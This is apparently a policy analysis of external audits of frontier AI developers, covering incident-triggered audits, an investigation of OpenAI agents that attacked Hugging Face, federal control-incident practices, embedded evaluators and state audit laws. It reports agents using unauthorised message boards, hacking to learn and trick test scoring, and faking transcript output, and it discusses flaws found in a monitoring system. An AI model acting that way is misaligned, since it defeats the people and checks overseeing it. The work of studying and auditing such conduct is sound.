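- The developer makes a major change to a model, its safeguards, its tools or the time it may work unsupervised.
- Tests or everyday use reveal a new dangerous ability.
- The developer starts an unusually large training run, or gives its own staff a powerful new model to work with.
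- An agent breaks the rules set for it, or nearly does.
- A fixed period has passed since the last audit.

METR argued for audits triggered by incidents soon after the Hugging Face breach. It proposed that developers log all such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, to learn what drove the agents' behaviour and how their training or working conditions produced it. Independent researchers would ideally conduct or at least review these investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

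*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers annual, semi-annual and more frequent schedules for a company's internal audits. If problems arise at random times, an annual audit will find one about six months after it starts, on average, and a quarterly audit after about six weeks. Both delays are longer than the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted only days.

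Audits triggered by events can start sooner than scheduled ones, but someone has to notice the event. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face, although Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports earlier signs of trouble. A developer would also have some freedom to decide which updates count as major, and several small updates can add up to a large change. Comparing each version with the last one audited, rather than with its immediate predecessor, would help detect this. A standard probably also needs audits at fixed intervals, to catch what the developer overlooked or preferred not to report.

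### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, to examine how its agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August. Its contributors were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood.

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days, starting on 29 July, and then asked them back twice, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a republished New York Times article. They spent six days at the company in total and could read the agents' logs only while there. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents'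 written reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. The investigators took no payment. They could not query the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers.

Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, and the report describes the transcripts as "extremely long". The investigators therefore relied heavily on AI to read them. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the incident, according to readers' comments on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. Wijk told the New York Times that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning. In one case, the AI did not make clear that an agent's action was plainly deceptive, though the investigators had no specific evidence that the omission was deliberate.

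Cotra said the team learned about the complex way the agents organised themselves only on its last day at OpenAI. The report would not have included this if the visit had not been extended beyond the two days originally planned.

The investigators could establish a good deal about the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. The motive agents gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring software. The records are open to some doubt because agents had deliberately faked some of the output in more than 7% of the transcripts. The fakes that the team found were easy to spot.

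However, the agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions most relevant to whether this could happen again. The team could not assess how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were adequate. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The team also did not check the claims in OpenAI's separate report, which it did not see before publication. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told the New York Times that the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was.

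OpenAI could also ask for redactions. According to the opening statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. This assurance is useful but covers only what the investigators could see. In product safety terms, the investigation was closer to an expert study of agreed questions than to an audit, since nobody had set requirements for OpenAI to meet.

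### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though the agencies say it may also suit companies that use such agents. NSA (2026) later encouraged every organisation using AI to adopt the practices.

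The main new term is "control incident", which occurs when an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures that define its task or keep humans in charge. The incident need not involve hacking or harm anyone outside the company. For example, an agent could cause one by making payments without permission. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

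If a tester tells an agent to attack a practice network, the attack is not a control incident, because the agent is following instructions. If the agent leaves the practice network on its own initiative and attacks a real company, that is a control incident. But if it does so because a hacker planted a hidden command in a web page it read, the agencies count the action as instructed. The company's security staff would then treat the case mainly as an ordinary cyberattack. An auditor counting control incidents would therefore need to know why the agent acted as well as what it did.

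The practices cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The general advice on containment is to limit what agents can reach, watch them closely and be able to stop them quickly.

NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to work with independent external auditors and evaluators to assess their controls, monitoring and methods for detecting incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This advice is for the preparation stage, so the auditors would start before an incident occurred. The agencies also say senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk before a training run, evaluation or release begins or resumes.

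After an incident, developers should preserve the model and logs, as the National Law Review explains. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check the findings. Two months earlier, METR's team had relied mostly on a model involved in the incident. The developer should also record its decision to restart and the remaining risk it has accepted, so that an auditor can check the decision later without relying on managers' memories.

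Developers should first file any legally required reports, such as cybersecurity incident reports to CISA. They can then voluntarily tell CAISI and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses, focusing on what the agent did without permission and why. With reports from several companies, the agencies might recognise a pattern that each company had taken for an isolated fault. The National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, so a developer that ignored them might have to justify that decision in court.

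### Developers first, victims later?

TechRadar's columnist objects that the practices neglect the victims. The organisations harmed, which included Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal, were not training or testing agents when they were affected. The columnist's company sells security services to businesses like these, but the complaint has some merit. The document gives victims no specific guidance, and it is less useful to them for detecting an intruding agent than it is to developers for detecting one inside their own systems.

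The practices advise developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including organisations that were not its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with them. Nobody can enforce this advice, and developers have often given notice late. According to TechRadar, OpenAI told Australia about its breach after 84 days. An organisation that kept logs for 90 days, which TechRadar describes as typical, would have had six days left to save the evidence. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies, by which time such logs would have been deleted.

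It makes practical sense to start with developers because they can stop the agents, they hold the records of the agents' reasoning, and there are only a handful of them, compared with tens of thousands of companies that use their models. NIST plans to extend the work. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it is considering a separate part of its main incident guidance for misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. It also wants to clarify how developers, companies that deploy models, and users should share responsibility.

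ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop discussed stronger contract terms on notification. These terms would help a developer's customers but not third parties that have no contract with the developer.

Voluntary reporting is harder to defend. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, told the New York Times that he believed the OpenAI incident was unprecedented but could not be sure, because companies did not have to report others. Voluntary reports are likely to be least complete where a company has most to lose. A legal duty to report would help. Developers might respond by interpreting "incident" narrowly, in which case the agencies' definition would be useful. Even without a new law, an auditor could compare a developer's internal incident log with what it told victims, CAISI and the NSA, and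 publish the delays.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring in "embedded evaluators", outside experts who would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the evaluators could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then made the same promise for his company.

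Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic later gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot block METR's publications. It can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture details, and METR can publicly dispute them. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three access tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish.

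OpenAI had already tried a smaller version. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring agents. They found several vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system during the review, so part of the assessment was out of date before publication.

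On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It presented the agreements as also supporting its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Redactions in narrow categories |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against the developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; pre-approved staff contacts |
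| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

The terms at OpenAI fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can ask to speak to other employees, but it can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's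 "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It is right about the standards, but Anthropic offered much broader access without them.

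METR's work on Anthropic shows what deeper access can add to a periodic review. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of the company's February risk report and found that the evidence, which included a survey on the use of Anthropic's models, did not adequately support the conclusion. In November, after months of deeper access, METR went beyond criticising Anthropic's case and published its own estimate that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). But Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, so readers still have to take part of the argument on trust.

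A periodic audit assesses a company against known criteria as of a specific date, and the company can prepare for it. Evaluators who stay at the company continuously can follow decisions as managers make them, hear from worried employees and check later whether a problem was fixed. But they may become friendly with the people whose work they judge, and companies worry that they will take secrets to rivals. The public also learns little from their presence unless they regularly write up their findings. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose range from a time-limited audit to continuous verification, but OpenAI's six-week and four-month projects are closer to long periodic audits.

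Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. Those inspectors work for a public authority, whereas METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. The comparison would be closer if evaluators could choose their own questions and a developer could not end their access because it disliked their findings.

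## Which American laws and pledges require an outside auditor?

Illinois is so far the only state whose law requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, and that duty starts in 2028. California and New York make developers publish their safety policies but do not require an audit. Under the Accord, an unenforceable pledge made at the White House on 29 September 2026, six companies are due to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. None of these texts sets a safety level that a model must reach.

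### The Accord and its first deadlines

The Accord is two pages long, and Trump published it on his Truth Social account. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among them. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

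- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

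A company could keep the pledge without a full audit by hiring an organisation that tests models, because the wording includes "or evaluator". The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish them.

On 3 December, the companies agreed with the White House that by 31 December they would hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place, CNA reports. The "minimum internal standards" for those controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditor could start a month before there is anything to audit against. It may need that month to learn how the company works, but if it helps to write the standards, it will later be checking its own work. If the standards are internal to each company, there could also be six different sets. The commitment on the board committee is weaker, as the companies say only that they "will aim"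 to have it meet by the end of January.

The White House statement, as CNA quotes it, does not name an auditor. OpenAI says its November agreements with METR and three other evaluators support its Accord commitments, and Anthropic could cite METR's work at the company. It is unclear whether either company counts these arrangements as the audit it promised.

There is also no penalty for missing a date. As Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that usually pursues companies for deceiving customers. A company that falsely claimed to have kept the pledge might still be sued over the claim, but probably not over the missing audit.

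### What Illinois will require

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the law's annual audit as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the operations total.

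The act covers only catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. An audit under the act need not examine fraud, emotional dependence or other harms below that scale.

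From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of unreleased model weights, and risks from models that only the company's own staff use. Every year, the developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with these duties.

The auditor gets access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

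The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer makes the redactions, for reasons such as trade secrets or national security, and must describe and justify them as far as it safely can. State officials also receive the redacted version, and the act gives them no clear right to the full one. Unless the attorney general went to court, the state might know no more about a serious weakness than the public does.

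Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Violations include skipping the audit and failing to follow the company's own framework. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the audit requirement covers. A published finding of non-compliance may well worry a developer more than the fine.

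The act defines a "critical safety incident" more narrowly than the federal agencies define a "control incident". It mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The attack on Hugging Face would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Illinois auditors who check how a company handles critical safety incidents could miss some of the episodes that led to the Accord.

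### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first of the three state laws. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and its duties have applied since January 2026 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report with each new model. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says the California, New York and Illinois laws are very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audit that Illinois requires.

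A developer in California must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it can comply by truthfully reporting that none did.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. California therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some means of checking it. Several contributors to the paper have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state's emergency office. The reasoning is sensible, but SB 53 depends more on trust than on verification. Without an auditor, officials have to rely mainly on documents that the company wrote, incident reports and employees who come forward.

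California passed two more laws in September 2026, and both regulate auditors rather than developers. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. The full text, available through GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states expressly that developers do not have to hire one. They have a modest reason to do so, because a developer that is later sued for harm can use the audit as relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case.

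AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct certain AI audits in California without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The requirement covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. "State law" presumably means California's, so someone auditing compliance with the Illinois act alone would not have to register.

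No state's audit duty for frontier developers begins in 2027. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", and she may be right about new bills and audits under the Accord.

### The standard column

| Measure | Who is covered | What is audited or disclosed | Start | Who sees the result | Penalty | Standard the auditor must apply |
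|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Accord | Six signatories | Audit of internal controls | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 | Board committee | None | Empty; the companies are to develop standards together |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Annual audit of compliance, including with the company's own framework | 1 January 2028 | The public and state officials, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Partly filled: "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
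| California SB 53 | Much the same developers | Framework, model reports and incidents; no audit | 1 January 2026 | Public, except confidential reports to the state | Up to $1 million per violation | Empty; no auditor required |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Framework, model reports and incidents; no audit | 1 January 2027 | Public, except confidential reports to the state | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Empty; no auditor required |
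| California SB 813 | Auditors seeking state designation | Their expertise, independence and methods | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | State agency and legislature | Suspension or loss of designation | Empty; the state is to identify standards |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors of compliance with state law | Registration details; audit reports | 1 January 2029 | Registry is public; the client gets the audit report | Removal from the registry, referral to the attorney general | Partly filled: rules on independence and conduct |

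Illinois has the fullest entry, but it mostly concerns how the auditor works. In accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the profession's rules for planning an audit, gathering enough evidence and reporting the result. They were a natural choice for legislators because courts and accountants know the phrase, but the profession wrote them for financial statements, which companies prepare under separate, detailed accounting rules. No comparable rules cover how a developer should protect model weights or when a model is too dangerous to release. The act also does not name a body to decide which AI practices are "best".

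Neither the Illinois act nor SB 813 mentions NIST, although the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* claims that state lawmakers are using NIST's risk management framework as a baseline. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on several of them. Illinois developers must describe how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", which would surely include NIST's work. But a company could explain that it had read the NIST guidance and preferred its own methods, and an auditor would have little ground to object. Under the Illinois act, what a developer must do depends mainly on its own framework.

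An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish standards for AI audits, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The commission would have written a minimum standard for legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. The enacted law has no commission. Instead, auditors who apply for designation must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, so they may end up writing much of the initial standard.

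The California Chamber of Commerce cited this gap in arguing against AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, its witness told legislators that the bill was "premature" because nobody had objective standards for judging an auditor's work, and warned that a registry without such standards would breed distrust. The chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but it is right that these standards are missing. However, they may never be written unless someone needs them, and the ban on unregistered auditors leaves more than two years to write some.

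### Auditing a company against its own promises

Suppose two developers each write a framework for protecting unreleased model weights. The first promises that two people will approve every request for access. Its auditor checks 200 requests and finds three with only one approval. The second promises "appropriate access controls" and lets any of its 300 engineers copy the weights without anyone else's approval.

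An auditor who checks each company against its own promises may have to report a deviation at the first company but probably can't report one at the second, even though the second is far easier to steal from. Someone comparing the two reports would wrongly conclude that the second company is more secure. Over time, the first company might also decide to promise less. The Illinois act strengthens this incentive by fining developers who break their own frameworks.

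The Illinois act also lets a developer weaken its promises if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Journalists and customers can then object, but the next auditor would have to work from the weaker text.

An outside standard that required two approvals at every company would expose the second developer. It would also let readers compare companies and would not change whenever a company found it inconvenient. But if a committee wrote the rule with human employees in mind, the rule might not cover an AI agent that can reach the weights. The first company might have noticed this danger and promised to keep agents away from the weights. If it broke that promise, an auditor who used only the outside standard would give it a clean report.

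Company promises can also cover new risks years before a standards committee agrees on them. They show what managers believed was necessary, so a broken promise is a useful warning even when the company still meets the minimum set by outside rules.

Illinois combines the two to a small extent. The state fixes the topics, so an auditor can fault a framework for omitting a topic but not for covering it weakly. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This rule is in the same section as the framework, so the annual audit covers it. An auditor could therefore report that a company had publicly called its safeguards strong when its own tests showed the opposite, even if the framework promised very little.

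A better audit would check the company against a short list of minimum standards set outside the company, then against its own promises, and report the two results separately. NIST could write some of the standards, such as rules for reporting uncertain test results. Others, such as how much risk of a biological attack to tolerate, are political decisions that NIST, as a measurement agency, has no mandate to make.

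### One federal rule or several state laws?

The White House wants Congress to override state AI laws. Its 2026 legislative framework would do so without creating a new regulator, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). Congress has not enacted the framework, and until it acts, the administration prefers that companies regulate themselves.

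Self-policing is faster than legislation. If the signatories keep to their dates, they will have auditors three months after signing the Accord, while Illinois gave developers almost 18 months. Companies can also revise their controls after an incident without waiting for a legislature to meet. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the conclusions of an earlier House task force on AI had been "rendered obsolete" by technical progress. Trump argued that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models, though the pledge he signed calls for outsiders to do roughly that.

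National rules would also be simpler for companies, and Levi and colleagues warn of an emerging patchwork of state laws. That patchwork is still small for frontier developers, who need only one compulsory audit at present because only Illinois requires one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers will operate in all of them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed this approach and calls it "reverse federalism".

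That could change if other states adopted audits with conflicting requirements, but the existing laws partly guard against this. SB 813 requires California's agency to accept, where practicable, reports that companies prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. Illinois would let a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state had designated as equivalent. In the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, an earlier version of the act, the federal document must require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. Nothing described so far would qualify, because the Accord is a pledge and the federal practices of October 2026 only recommend external auditors.

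Critics of self-policing mainly object that nobody can make a company keep its word when doing so becomes expensive. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack on Hugging Face. An external auditor might have taken those concerns to the board, but under the Accord as reported, the board could have accepted the risk in private. The Illinois act would have required the company to publish at least a redacted account of any material deviation.

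State law also has weaknesses. The fines are small, the attorney general's office would need staff who understand frontier models, and a company can pass with a vague framework.

A federal law could provide uniform rules and enforcement if it required audits and the publication of their results. The Accord acknowledges that writing its measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump still opposes federal legislation, according to Duball, and Congress has not agreed on any. If Congress overrode the state laws without adding a federal audit, it would end the country's only mandatory audit of frontier developers, possibly before the first one had taken place.

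## Who should decide who may audit, and who should pay?

A frontier developer usually picks its own assessor, decides what the assessor may see, and can end the work. It often pays the assessor too. No official body decides who is qualified. Experience in other industries suggests that this arrangement can badly distort findings, although it is probably fine for companies to keep paying if someone else chooses the auditor or supervises it closely.

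### How a developer can influence the result

An auditor who hopes to work for the same company next year has a reason to soften criticism. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes two less obvious problems. An evaluator may agree to a narrow scope, and customers may mistake its favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. An evaluator may also be judging controls it helped to design.

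Refusing a fee removes only one of these pressures. METR and Redwood Research took no money for investigating the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI still decided how long they could stay and which questions they could ask.

Letting a developer choose its auditor can distort the result even if everyone is honest. Suppose a model is close enough to a risk limit that each of five auditors has a 30% chance of passing it. A randomly assigned auditor would pass it 30% of the time. If the developer can find out what all five would conclude before choosing one, and the auditors judge independently, the chance that at least one would pass it is $1-0.7^5$, or about 83%. Real auditors share methods and would agree more often, so the gap would be smaller, but the developer would still gain from comparing auditors first.

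Funding can also compromise a test before anyone runs it. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that the research group Epoch AI built with OpenAI's money. OpenAI secretly had access to the questions and many of the answers. Manheim and colleagues point out that such access can invalidate a benchmark even if the company never trains on the questions, because the access can still influence which models or methods the company selects.

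### Evidence from accounting and pollution control

The best-known failure is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audit of Enron, an energy company. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year, after hiding debts in accounts that Andersen had approved. Andersen clearly had a lot to lose by upsetting Enron, but one scandal can't show how often fees distort audits.

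An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, provides better evidence. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on airborne particles, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less.

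The experiment is strong evidence that auditors can report much more honestly under different rules. But it changed several things at once, so it doesn't show whether assignment, payment or repeat measurements mattered most. AI audits would also be harder to repeat than pollution readings, because many of their conclusions depend on judgement.

After Enron, Congress took a milder approach to American accounting. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and made a committee of the company's board responsible for hiring the auditor. Listed companies still pay their auditors. The Accord has a similar board committee, but according to the National Law Review, the committee oversees the auditor's reports and the company itself finds the auditor.

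### Why developers want control

An auditor with full access may see unreleased model weights, unpatched security flaws and details of how a model could help someone build a weapon. A developer that chooses its own auditor can vet the auditor's staff and avoid a firm that also works for a rival.

However, a developer can protect its secrets without choosing the auditor. Manheim and colleagues note that financial auditors get comprehensive access to a company's internal records and keep them confidential. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill discussed below, would let developers ban copying or make auditors read documents on site, but would require developers to give auditors access to whatever the audit reasonably requires. If an outside body assigned auditors, a developer could still have the right to reject one for stated reasons, such as work for a competitor.

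Developers are also among the few organisations that can afford frequent, deep audits. CAISI's budget is small, and charities that fund evaluators have their own priorities. It seems fair, too, that the companies creating the risk should pay to check it. But their money could go through a common fund, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes. The fund would have separate management to reduce the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool money. Assessors would need good security and a record of finding weaknesses in models.

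### Five models

**Existing accreditation** would require the fewest new institutions. An accreditation body would apply ISO and IEC rules, and could withdraw its approval from a bad auditor. Desai argues that AI audits could build on the standards for competence, independence and quality control that the assurance profession has spent decades developing. But there are still no agreed criteria for the audit itself, and the developer would still choose and pay the auditor.

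A state registry, like the one California has enacted, mainly lets customers identify auditors and binds those auditors to rules of conduct. It is cheap and leaves the market open to new firms, but it does little to establish whether an auditor can evaluate a frontier model.

**Federal licensing** would create a barrier to entry and a way to remove bad auditors. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues for it on the grounds that public officials should oversee private experts, because government can't keep pace with the technology and industry can't be trusted to evaluate itself. Fathom is a non-profit that takes no corporate donations, but it is hardly neutral about this model, having spent two years developing it.

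The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license auditors. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". It would check whether the developer followed its own safety framework and whether the framework was good enough, which the Illinois audit does not do. CAISI could revoke a licence if an auditor lost its independence or used obsolete methods. CAISI would get $100 million a year for three years, plus fees from auditors and developers. Transformer notes that the draft would not force developers to follow an auditor's recommendations.

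Manheim and colleagues propose **an audit standards board**, a permanent body similar to those in accounting, aviation and nuclear power. They distinguish standards for AI systems from standards for how to audit them, and argue that any fixed text will soon be out of date. The board would keep revising audit methods and would also look at how developers build models and at their safety culture. They consider standards written by industry especially vulnerable to capture, where companies end up controlling the rules. A board would not by itself change who hires the auditor.

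**A clearinghouse** is the most far-reaching option. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, support new audit firms and assign an auditor to each job. The paper slightly overstates the problem when it says safety claims rely entirely on companies and the vendors they select, since CAISI and UK AISI also test models. However, developers control access to most of those tests too.

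The clearinghouse comes closest to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat. Its main weakness is that joining is voluntary. The developers most likely to dislike an assigned auditor are also the most likely to stay out, and each one that does leaves less money for the rest of the system. A purchaser as large as the federal government could give them a reason to join by buying only from participants.

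| Model | Who writes the standard | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who disciplines a bad auditor | What would have to be created |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing accreditation | ISO and IEC for auditors' conduct; nobody yet for audit criteria | Developer | Developer | Accreditation body | Audit criteria and an accreditation programme |
| California registry | The state, for conduct only | Developer | Developer | The state, by removal from the registry | The registry, before registration becomes compulsory in 2029 |
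| Licensing under the Great American AI Act draft | CAISI, through guidelines and licensing | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer, with fees to CAISI | CAISI, by revoking the licence | Licensing rules and staff |
| Audit standards board | The board | Not settled by a board alone | Not settled by a board alone | An accreditor or regulator that uses the board's standards | The board and a way to enforce its standards |
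| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, for auditors' qualifications | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in, through fees | The clearinghouse, with government oversight | The clearinghouse, its fee system and a pool of auditors |

These models can be combined. A board could write the standards, an accreditation body could apply them, and a clearinghouse could assign the auditors who qualified.

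### How licensing would work in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the licensing proposals. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the Great American AI Act. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with Trahan among the cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would move licensing from CAISI to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

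The first of the bill's two kinds of outside check is an annual audit of whether a developer follows its own framework. The audit requirement applies to companies that, over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor does not need a licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

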